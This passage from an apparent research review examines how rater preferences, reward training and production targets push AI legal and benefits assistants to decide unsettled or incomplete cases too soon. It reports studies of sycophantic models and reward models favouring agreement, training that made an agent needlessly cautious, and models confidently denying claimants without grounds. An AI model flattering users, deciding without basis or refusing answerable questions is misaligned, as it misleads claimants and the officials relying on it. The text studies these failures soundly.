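Psychological studies of advisors, rather than chatbots, have found more favourable reactions to doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which a total of 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. In most of the studies, participants then rated the advice. They judged advisors who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not mark advisors down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. In the two studies where participants chose between advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

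Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of this work, mentions one exception. Participants disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident qualified the advice with "probably". The familiar caveat "She probably does not qualify, but this is not legal advice" takes that form. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval to a forecast tended to make people more willing to use it instead of their own. This held in all but one of the studies they describe, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

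These results fit the idea that people object to an advisor's self-doubt more than to uncertainty in the subject itself. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (*Cognition*, 2024) states a related finding in its title. A grounded flag uses only the impersonal form, because it reports that the law is unsettled, not how the assistant feels.

The forecasting result could reverse in benefits work, however. People know that forecasts can be wrong, so giving a range of outcomes looks competent. A caseworker may assume that the eligibility rules have an answer, and may take a report of an open question as a sign that the assistant didn't search properly. Citing both panels' rulings should help, but the forecasting experiments didn't test this.

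Zhou and colleagues also used a trivia game to study how people respond to hedged answers. The 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones, and looked up roughly 90 percent of the weakened ones. So an assistant can seem certain without saying that it is. The flat denial of the packer's claim contains no word about confidence, but a caseworker would still probably read it as settled law.

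Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback on each decision. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97 percent of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers early on and scored only 86 percent, even in the rounds where the hedges were accurate. A group that saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered to 98 percent. The samples were small groups of Americans answering trivia questions, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players. Even so, the results suggest that the phrases reward models penalize can be very useful to readers, and that overconfidence may do more lasting damage than excess caution.

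The legal experts in the workshops run by Cheong and colleagues come closest to the relevant profession, and they preferred information and follow-up questions to a definitive judgment. Each expert picked two to four cases to consider from a set of 33, drawn from an online legal advice forum and from practice. Many of their reasons concerned who was giving the advice more than the state of the law. They worried about unauthorized legal practice and about systems that bear no professional liability for bad advice. One participant thought that tools built for attorneys carried less risk of misuse, and participants who used AI more were more open to detailed, tailored answers. Their preference for information is therefore not quite a preference for expressed doubt. The experts were also deciding how a chatbot ought to behave rather than choosing the better of two finished replies.

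### Whether a rating expresses a preference

All of this assumes that raters have a view about doubt and that their ratings reveal it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on ratings.) They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.

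To test this, they looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot replies, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 of these inconsistencies in which prompt, reply and model were identical, and judged that 57 percent reflected no real preference. In one such case, a person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 32 percent looked like preferences formed on the spot. One person gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

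Raters can read a flag on an open legal question in the same two ways. A rater could see the reply on the packer's claim as a fair account of a real conflict or as a failure to answer, and might switch between the two from day to day.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. Inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, so their inconsistency did not average out.

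Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the prompt's content and framing. They accept that ratings probably reflect stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. A denial that cites a repealed statute would be such a case if the rater knew about the repeal, but the packer's claim would be one only if someone had told the rater about the two panels.

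For training, the source of a preference can matter as much as its size. Raters might choose the decisive reply 60 percent of the time because they all lean mildly towards it, or because a fifth of them always choose it and the rest pick at random. The reward model learns the same average score gap in both cases. In the second case, though, four-fifths of the raters have no preference to override, so a rubric that clearly explains what counts as a good flag might change the result considerably.

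### Approval from users

Developers can also train on users' approval. Unlike preference raters, users typically see a single reply to their own question and may rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained the following week that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Small user trials had looked good before launch, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The published account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so it is only suggestive evidence about user approval.

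The incident concerned agreement with users, and its effect on an open legal question depends on what the user wants to hear. If the caseworker tells the assistant that she plans to deny the claim because childcare is a personal matter, agreeing with her leads to the same missed escalation as favouring decisive answers. If she had planned to refer the question to counsel, agreeing would favour escalating it. A claimant using a public chatbot would presumably prefer to hear that she qualifies.

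Reward models can also favour agreement with the user, even without data from users. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time, and subtracting a single direction did not fix this without causing other problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models acting as graders preferred sycophantic replies in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred them only about half the time. But those people were judging flattery aimed at someone else, and they might have been more generous to a reply that praised their own opinion. Studies of paid raters could therefore underestimate how much users reward agreement.

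### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked government lawyers or caseworkers to rate two answers to the same legal question, one that flagged the question as unsettled and one that didn't. The workshops involved legal experts but no such pairs, and the tests of hedging relied almost entirely on questions with known answers. They are relevant to the link between ratings and reward models, but only for doubt expressed in a phrase or a number.

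The experiments give some idea of how reward models treat hedging and length. They provide no evidence on how raters react to a file left open, which a caseworker with a quota might care about most. They also don't show whether naming the conflicting authorities would remove the penalty for doubt, or whether lawyers, who routinely argue about open questions, would penalize doubt.

The reward models tested are also public and mostly small, while the companies behind the leading assistants rarely release the ones they use in training. The 60 percent preference for decisive replies is therefore still an assumption, and the true figure among caseworkers or agency lawyers could be above or below 50 percent.

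## Tests on models: how often they decide too soon, and what prompting and training change

A finished model reflects everything in its training, including ratings that its developer may never publish. Tests on finished models show how often they decide too soon, but not whether raters, targets or something else caused this.

### Unemployment claims with missing facts

The test closest to the packer's case also concerns unemployment benefits. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law for *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), covering matters such as quitting, dismissal for misconduct and availability for work. They drew on the internal guide that the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment uses to teach its adjudicators when they know enough to decide. In 56 percent of the questions, the researchers left out one to four critical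 facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The rest contained everything needed for a decision.

In one of their scenarios, a worker quits within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. Under the guide, adjudicators should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, but the scenario doesn't include that information. The cut looks so steep that a reader could easily decide without asking.

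Afane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. They answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases correctly but averaged 15 percent on the inconclusive ones. Overall, they scored between 42 and 54 percent, below the 56 percent that a program would have scored by replying "inconclusive" to every question.

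The models did especially poorly when a single fact was missing. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM gave the right answer in 7 percent of those cases, while GPT 5.2 reached 70 percent when four facts were missing. The errors could also have hurt claimants. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the inconclusive cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

The instructions may explain part of this result. The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and did not offer "inconclusive" as an answer. An agency that wants quick decisions could easily write the same instruction, so the test is realistic, but it is weaker evidence that training gave the models a fixed habit of deciding.

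### Stricter instructions and their side effects

The researchers then gave three of the systems a longer prompt, with instructions to check each statutory requirement, deadline and threshold and to assume no facts beyond those in the question. If critical information was missing, the systems were to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts. The table shows the effect of this prompt and of some other methods.

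| System and method | Complete cases correct | Inconclusive cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, stricter prompt | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, stricter prompt | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, stricter prompt | 68% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2, stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 57% |
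| GPT 5.2, several lines of reasoning and a search for gaps | 53% | 96% |
| SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

With the stricter prompt, GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30 to 90 percent on inconclusive cases but fell from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones, because it had begun to withhold decisions in clear cases. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds but still decided more than half of the cases it should have left open. The same instructions can therefore make one model too cautious and leave another too quick to decide, so an agency would have to test its own model.

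GPT 5.2 became less accurate on inconclusive cases when Afane and colleagues combined the stricter prompt with five well-known techniques, such as reasoning step by step, taking a majority over several attempts, or having copies of the model debate. Accuracy fell to between 49 and 64 percent, from 90 percent with the prompt alone. They also cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining and that larger models were no better. Long reasoning may lead models towards an answer because they treat the question as solvable at each step, although neither result proves this.

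Which error matters more depends on the cases an office receives. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of unemployment claims. They suggest that their method, SPEC, would have an even larger advantage in practice, which is true compared with the standard prompts. But if 87 percent of cases were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt would score about 87 percent overall, and the most cautious method in the table would score about 90, slightly ahead of SPEC's 89. Both would still do badly on the clear cases and make those claimants wait unnecessarily.

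Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests. The scores are for systems that some agencies may still use, but not for the best ones they could buy. The comparison between methods on the same model will probably stay useful longer than any single score.

### A checklist before the decision

SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists, is the researchers' own method. It makes the model establish what the law requires before it considers the outcome, and it works as follows:

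1. A search step collects the relevant passages of the statutes, case law and adjudication guide. It keeps each passage whole and in its original wording, and may draw no conclusions.
2. A planning step writes instructions for the later stages that fit the particular question.
3. One copy of the model turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from case law.
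4. Another copy compares the checklist with the case. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote the supporting words, and otherwise marks it as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item could change the outcome.
5. A supervising copy reviews both results and may overturn them. For instance, it may find that the stated facts reasonably imply something the previous copy had marked as missing.
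6. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the case. If one does, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that an adjudicator should obtain.

Under this method, a stated fact counts as true unless another stated fact contradicts it, so the method doesn't require proof of everything the claimant says. If the claimant and employer disagree about a fact that decides the case, the disagreement counts as a gap.

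SPEC was right in 89 percent of complete cases and the same share of inconclusive ones. It used Sonnet 4.5, which had been right in 8 percent of inconclusive cases with the standard prompt, so the model could evidently recognise most of the gaps when the procedure made it look for them. That is encouraging, because an agency can change a procedure without retraining a model.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Accuracy on inconclusive cases fell to 75 percent when a single copy of the model did all three jobs, and to 70 percent when one copy did both the checking and the supervising. They conclude that the independent supervisor contributes most. However, a five-point difference on about 140 questions could be chance, so the evidence for separating the jobs overall is stronger than the evidence for any one part.

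Scores would probably be lower in a real office for other reasons too. The same team designed the method and the test, and it created the gaps by deleting facts from complete scenarios. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files are messier, because information may be ambiguous and people may disagree about whether a fact is legally relevant.

### Why the packer's claim would get through

The Colorado study tests models on cases with missing facts, not unsettled law. Afane and colleagues describe ambiguity in what a rule means as a separate problem. Their results show that models often overlook a reason to wait, and an open legal question is probably harder to notice than a missing fact.

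A written checklist makes missing facts easy to spot. In the packer's case, the checklist would include whether she had good cause connected with the work, and the file would contain undisputed facts on that item. If the search had found only Panel B's rulings, SPEC could mark every item as addressed and deny the claim. If it had found both panels' rulings, the checklist would contain two incompatible requirements, and the published steps don't explain how to handle them. The system might answer "inconclusive" and send the caseworker to interview the packer again, which couldn't resolve the conflict between the panels.

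An extra stage could cover this by checking, once the checklist is built, who has interpreted each legal requirement, whether any of those interpretations conflict, and whether a higher body has chosen between them. This extension is untested and would depend heavily on the search step, because a model can't detect a conflicting ruling that the search never returned, whereas it can detect a missing fact by reading the file.

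Open questions are also probably much rarer than incomplete files, which makes accuracy on settled questions more important. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims depend on unsettled law, and an assistant is right 89 percent of the time on both kinds of claim. It would flag about 45 of the 50 open questions and get about 105 of the 950 settled ones wrong. If all of those errors were needless escalations, they would make up about 70 percent of its flags.

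A model can notice that something is missing and still not ask a useful question about it. In *QuestBench* (2025), cited by Afane and colleagues, models chose the right clarifying question for incomplete logic and mathematics problems only 40 to 50 percent of the time, even when they could solve the complete versions. Raising a grounded flag takes a similar skill, because the model has to name the exact point of law that is unsettled.

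### Eight models, eight thresholds

The Colorado test counts correct answers but doesn't measure how uncertain a model must be before it hands over a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this for the cost model described earlier, using records of human decisions on hotel bookings, loan applications, abusive comments and film ratings. A model first predicted what the person had done, then saw its prediction and chose whether to escalate.

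Each case came with a hint about how reliable the model's prediction was likely to be, such as that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied this percentage to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they treat as the model's implied threshold.

The thresholds ran from about 53 percent to over 100 percent. A value over 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint indicated certainty. GPT-5-mini was at 53 percent and GPT-5-nano, from the same company, was at 91. Under the cost formula, GPT-5-mini's threshold would be right if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano's if it were about eleven times as bad. Nobody had told either model how bad an error was. An agency that swapped one for the other to save money could substantially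 change its escalation rate without meaning to.

Models also misjudged their own accuracy. To infer a model's estimate of its accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and checked which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The implied estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66 percent. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual 78 percent, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one condition on loans and 27 points too high in another on abusive comments. A single calibration figure for a benefits assistant could likewise hide overconfidence about good cause and excessive doubt about wage records.

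The researchers then tried to correct two of the models by telling them that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, letting them reason more, or both. The table shows how often each model made the best choice under the cost formula.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
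| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, neither extra reasoning nor a cost to weigh did much alone. With more reasoning, it predicted better but escalated less, which fits the results from Colorado. Reasoning became useful when the model also had a cost to weigh. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

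This is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of a target. If stating how serious an error would be changes how often a model escalates, stating that every open case counts against the office would probably change it too, in the other direction. The researchers did not test such a prompt.

### Why the near-perfect result depends on the hint

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got their best results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, or training it further, on examples that worked through the cost formula in full, starting from the accuracy in the hint. The examples covered three of the four kinds of decision and cost ratios from 2 to 50. After training, the model made the recommended choice almost every time, even on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

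Without the hint, its accuracy fell to about 84 percent, and even that overstates how well it decided. The model still followed the steps but made up an accuracy estimate, usually between 75 and 85 percent. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98 percent, so any estimate in that range leads to escalation, which is usually correct. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75 percent, so the choice depends on the estimate. There the model did little better than chance, choosing correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

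The model had learned to do arithmetic with a number it was given, but not to recognise when its own answers were likely to be wrong. An agency can supply such a number if it has many past cases with known outcomes, as lenders do. For the packer's claim, the only available number would reflect the office's habits.

Better self-assessment similarly requires examples labelled by whether the model's attempt was correct. Shaikh argues that an accurate estimate of a model's own success matters more than a cleverer rule for using it, and proves a limit on the extra loss a poor estimate can cause. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes four times as many. His first test on real models used computer code, where running a program can supply the label, but no such label exists for an open legal question.

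### Answers to contested questions of law

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 hard questions from real cases. Each question gave the facts and both parties' arguments and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again, even at the setting meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible. These models are now several generations old, so the finding is better evidence that models can fail this way than of how often they do now.

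Unstable answers are a serious problem for a benefits office, since two claimants with the same facts could get different advice on the same day. But an assistant could also use this instability by answering a question several times in the background and looking harder for conflicting authority if the answers differed.

Agreement between the answers would prove much less, because a model could repeat Panel B's reading every time. In the Colorado study, GPT 5.2 scored only 58 percent on inconclusive cases when the majority of several attempts counted as its answer, so repeated attempts often agreed on a decision that none of them should have made. That test involved missing facts, but there is no obvious reason repetition would work better for missing authorities.

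A single answer can also hide that other readings were possible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the Snell case, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Newsom consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of the word. A model asked about the trampoline gave an unqualified yes with a neat explanation, but it gave the opposite answer when prompted differently. Using a model this way assumes that the question has one right answer and that the model can reliably find it. A caseworker who asks only once what "connected with the work" means sees one confident reading and misses the disagreement that a judge may discover by trying several prompts.

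### Disagreement between models

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how differently models read the same rule. Five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from the written principles that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one on equality and fair treatment, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

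The researchers express disagreement as entropy, a measure of how evenly the verdicts are divided:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of models that reach verdict y. If all five agree, D is zero. With base-2 logarithms, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives about 0.97.

He and colleagues tested 12 instructions modelled on the methods judges use to interpret statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, models without these instructions disagreed the most or nearly the most. When narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, models without instructions tended to side with the broad one, although this varied by model and by rule. Choosing a model therefore also meant choosing a method of interpretation.

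The rules were principles for chatbots, many much vaguer than a statute, and the models are older and fairly small. A benefits statute would probably cause less disagreement. But "connected with the work" can also be read narrowly or broadly, and Panel A's reading is arguably the broader of the two. Two assistants with different defaults could give the packer opposite answers even if both had all the facts.

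Telling every model to read statutes narrowly would make their answers more consistent. That would be sensible if the department's counsel had chosen this method of interpretation, but if a contractor chose it to make the answers agree, it would only hide the open question. To find unsettled questions, it makes more sense to let the models disagree and have someone check why. They may disagree because a rule is badly drafted or because one model is weak, so a split vote isn't enough reason to escalate until someone has checked.

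### A benchmark with a label for open questions

Common legal benchmarks are little help in measuring how often models decide too soon. Afane and colleagues reviewed five, including *LegalBench* and the tax benchmark *SARA*, and found that all of them assume the question contains enough information for a definite answer. A model could therefore get the top score without ever having to recognise a case it should not decide.

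*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes tests that would include open questions. Graders would check whether the cited authority supports each important legal claim for the right place, date and type of case. In the paper's main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. One rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but a neighbouring provision gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days citing the first rule would pass a test that only checks whether the citation exists and is relevant.

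Their scheme labels a claim "unsettled" when reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority decides the point. It also records whether the reply should answer, narrow its claim, ask for facts, warn, correct a false assumption or abstain, and a good reply can do several of these at once. An argument for one side can earn credit even if it later loses, as long as the reply presents it as an argument and discloses the authority against it. A provisional analysis in favour of Panel A would meet that standard.

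So far, the scheme has had only a small trial. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three possible answers to each, then labelled 42 claim-authority pairs in the 18 answers. They did not test any models. The listed targets of the questions included outdated rules, false assumptions and overstated sources, but not direct conflicts between authorities. The trial did show that a general refusal avoids false claims but still fails, because it withholds information that the law clearly supports.

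### Rewards for holding back

Besides using instructions and checklists, which don't alter a model's training, a developer can change the training reward so that abstaining sometimes earns more than answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns *a*. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model does better to abstain when p is below (1 + a)/2. That threshold is 0.5 when a = 0 and 0.8 when a = 0.6, which matches the benefits office's threshold before anyone added a penalty for open cases.

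Another approach rewards models for stating their confidence accurately. The model states the probability that its answer is right, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70 percent of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70 percent, and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

Both rewards need an answer key, which open questions lack. The first also gives *a* for any abstention, even a reflexive one on a settled question. A model that always abstained would score 0.6 per question, more than it would get by answering everything with 75 percent accuracy.

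Such rewards can also fail because the model rarely produces a flag to reward. One common training method has a model write several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the earlier calculation, preference training reduced the rate of flags to 1.7 percent. With eight replies per question, such a model would produce at least one flag for only about 13 percent of open questions, leaving no flag to reinforce on the rest. The developer would probably have to train the model on examples of good flags first.

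### Training with an automation goal

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer support agent trained to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. The goal was to increase automation, the share of conversations closed without a human operator, while keeping critical errors below 5 percent of the conversation segments that experts reviewed. This is close to a throughput target with a limit on errors.

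The agent could answer, ask a question, hand the conversation to an operator, or return it to general routing. Its design allowed a handoff when the customer asked for one, when the request needed powers the agent lacked, or when a dispute remained unresolved. The agent was not supposed to hand off a question just because it was difficult if it could find the answer in its sources.

The training reward was narrower than this policy. Simplified, and leaving out a bonus for looking up the right documents, an answer earned:

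p × (0.3 + 0.7c) × penalties

In this formula, p is the share of the answer's factual claims that the agent's evidence supports, and c measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer covers. A handoff could earn credit only if the customer's last message contained words typical of a request for a human, or if the question required no document search and none of the agent's attempts had looked up customer records. An eligible handoff still lost credit if another attempt at the same conversation produced a higher-scoring answer.

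Half of the 4,270 training conversations were designed to require a document search. In those, a handoff could earn credit only if the customer seemed to ask for a human, so an agent could score zero even when it correctly recognised that it lacked the authority to resolve a request. The packer's question would also require a search, because a proper answer depends on finding both panels' rulings. Under a reward like this, referring the question to counsel would earn nothing, however well the agent explained the referral.

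The reward did give some credit for honesty. If the agent openly said it could not answer an unanswerable question, the formula treated c as at least 0.5, so a fully supported refusal could earn up to 0.65 before penalties instead of the 0.3 it might otherwise have earned. This credit applied only to refusals written as answers, not to handoffs.

Training made the agent answer more often. On 500 conversations that human operators had originally handled, the untrained model gave a text answer in 72.3 percent, and the final agent in 88.9 percent. The final agent's questions, handoffs and returns to routing together made up at most the remaining 11.1 percent. According to an automated judge, the share of outcomes that met the customer's need fell from 89.0 to 71.5 percent. The judge counted ignored requests for a human, irrelevant answers and several other faults as failures.

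But the answers became much more reliable. The judge found unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules in 68.6 percent of the untrained model's answers and in 8.6 percent of the final agent's. In a live trial against the bank's older rule-based bot, the new agent raised automation from 63.3 to 80.8 percent, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours. Experts found errors in 9.3 percent of the new agent's conversations and 25.9 percent of the old bot's. The new agent's critical-error rate was 0.7 percent.

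These results suggest that a project with an automation goal can increase automation and reduce errors together when the reward checks every claim against evidence. But the goal applied to the whole project, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of better documents, tools and training. The questions were also about one company's rules, which the company could clarify whenever it found a gap. Editors added missing rules to the documents before training, but a benefits office can't fill a gap in the statute that way.

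### How training can produce needless caution

In the same project, training also pushed a model in the opposite direction, toward saying too little. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only the share of supported claims, the agent gave text answers in 77.6 percent of conversations, compared with 81.2 percent when the reward also counted coverage, and it met customers' needs less often. An agent can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little, and a reward for accuracy alone doesn't discourage this.

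Filtering the training examples had a larger effect. The team had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, handle past conversations and trained their own model to imitate it. When they removed examples with flawed answers, their model's rate of flawed answers fell from 19.5 to 13.6 percent. But the share of conversations it answered also fell, from 70.5 to 60.2 percent, and it returned many more conversations to general routing. The filter probably caused this, because it could reject only written answers and kept every handoff and exit. A legal assistant trained on examples filtered for errors could become too cautious in the same way if nobody checked whether its referrals were necessary.

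The team also rewarded replies for matching the structure and tone of good operator replies, as scored by a judge that agreed fairly well with human raters. The resulting agent beat the final agent on structure and tone in 74.2 percent of comparisons that were not ties. But 23.5 percent of its answers were flawed, up from 17.2 percent before the change, and it automated fewer live conversations than the final agent. This is direct evidence that rewarding what looks like a good reply can increase unsupported claims, though the reward was for style and not for decisive answers.

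About a quarter of the factual claims in the operators' old replies also lacked full support in the sources available to the agent, often because the operators could see customer records that it couldn't. Imitating those replies would have taught the agent to state things it had no way of knowing, so the team rewarded only the claims it could verify. Old benefits files would pose the same problem. If a caseworker denied a claim after counsel told her over the phone to follow Panel B, but the file contains only the denial, a model trained on it would learn to deny the claim without asking anyone.

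## Audits and natural experiments: officials under production targets

Old case files also reflect the targets that officials worked under. If a quota pushed caseworkers to decide early, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, even without a quota. Agencies set production targets for people long before they had AI assistants, and auditors and economists have studied some of the results. Most of the officials they studied were short of facts or time, and few faced an unsettled legal question.

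### Credit for veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processes disability claims in stages. One employee gathers the evidence and marks the claim ready, and another decides it. If the second employee finds something missing, she can defer the claim. Staff deferred claims nearly 832,000 times in fiscal year 2018.

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union that represents most of these staff, told a Senate committee in its *Statement for the Record* (2021) that an employee who defers a claim may earn less production credit than one who advances it, even if she spent hours on the file before finding the gap. Employees who fall short of the production standard can be disciplined. AFGE argued that this encourages staff to advance or deny claims too early, and it asked for equal credit for deferring and advancing a claim. In the cost model, the lost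 credit is a penalty L that the employee bears for each deferral.

AFGE has an obvious interest in easier standards, and its statement gave no figures on how often anyone decided early for this reason. But the VA Office of Inspector General had already noted a related problem in *Deferrals in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2019). Employees who wrongly marked a claim ready would still receive credit for work that others then had to correct.

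The auditors examined a random sample of 100 of the roughly 116,000 deferrals that staff made between February and April 2018. They estimated that 20 percent were unwarranted, because some or all of the extra work was unnecessary. In 24 percent, the employee had not chosen the best reason from the menu, and 48 percent lacked the required reference to a manual or regulation. Some deferrals had more than one of these faults. With a sample of 100, the true share of unwarranted deferrals could plausibly be between about 12 and 28 percent.

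Unwarranted deferrals in the sample delayed claims by an average of 43 days. One deferral was to request records that the file already showed were unavailable, and the veteran waited an extra 41 days. The auditors estimated that 7,000 deferrals led to unnecessary medical examinations, although VA disputed that projection.

The opposite mistake seems to have been even more common. VA's software labels a deferral "avoidable" when someone wrongly marked the claim ready, and 61 percent of deferrals in fiscal year 2018 had that label. The label isn't fully reliable, because the auditors estimated that staff chose the wrong reason for about 12,800 of the 116,000 deferrals. Even so, the system clearly produced many premature handovers and many needless deferrals, so a manager who pushed the total number of deferrals up or down would probably reduce one error and increase the other. The number of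 premature decisions is unknown because the auditors sampled only deferrals, not claims that staff should have deferred but didn't.

Employees had little chance to learn which of their deferrals were unnecessary. When a supervisor cancelled a deferral, nobody told the employee who had made it, and the performance standards of the time did not hold employees accountable for cancelled deferrals.

The software also made a good deferral hard to write. For claims marked ready, nearly every reason allowed only 250 characters of explanation. A request for a medical opinion allowed 6,000, and some employees who needed no opinion chose it for the space. The grounded flag on the packer's claim is about 720 characters long, too long for the 250-character limit. The menu's main reasons were evidence, issue, exam and development, and none of the options under them covered a disagreement about what the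 law means.

The deferral figures are therefore about missing facts and procedural mistakes. They can't show that production credit caused either error, because the auditors did not compare staff who lost credit for deferring with staff who kept it.

### Current pressure on claims staff

It is unclear whether employees still lose credit for deferring a claim. AFGE's *Department of Veterans’ Affairs*, a 2026 briefing for Congress, criticises the performance standards for claims staff but doesn't mention deferrals. In an undated release, AFGE complained that the credit system ignores how complex claims have become, and called for a study of how long they take. If a difficult claim earns little more credit than an easy one, employees have a reason to hurry through it, whatever the rule on deferrals.

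The pressure has probably grown since 2021. According to NOTUS's recent news report *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, employees can face an improvement plan that may end in dismissal if they miss their production targets or spend less than 80 percent of their yearly hours actively working on cases. A lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that overburdened staff have an incentive to approve whatever an automated tool suggests.

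VA's most prominent target concerns its backlog of claims that have waited at least 125 days, which has fallen from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000. A deferred claim stays open and moves closer to the 125-day limit. Denying the claim removes it from the count, and an appeal starts a new clock. Several employees described this effect to NOTUS. VA denied 35 percent of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to internal figures.

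VA says its accuracy has improved, and its public figures show that about 83 percent of claims have no errors, up from 79 percent in 2024. Lisa Van Haeren of the Inspector General's office replied that her auditors find more errors than VA does because VA uses a limited checklist. The rise in denials is only suggestive evidence, because a 2022 law changed the mix of claims by making millions more veterans eligible, and VA has lost 2,400 claims processors under the current administration. Some of the additional denials may also be correct.

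### The Philadelphia authorizer

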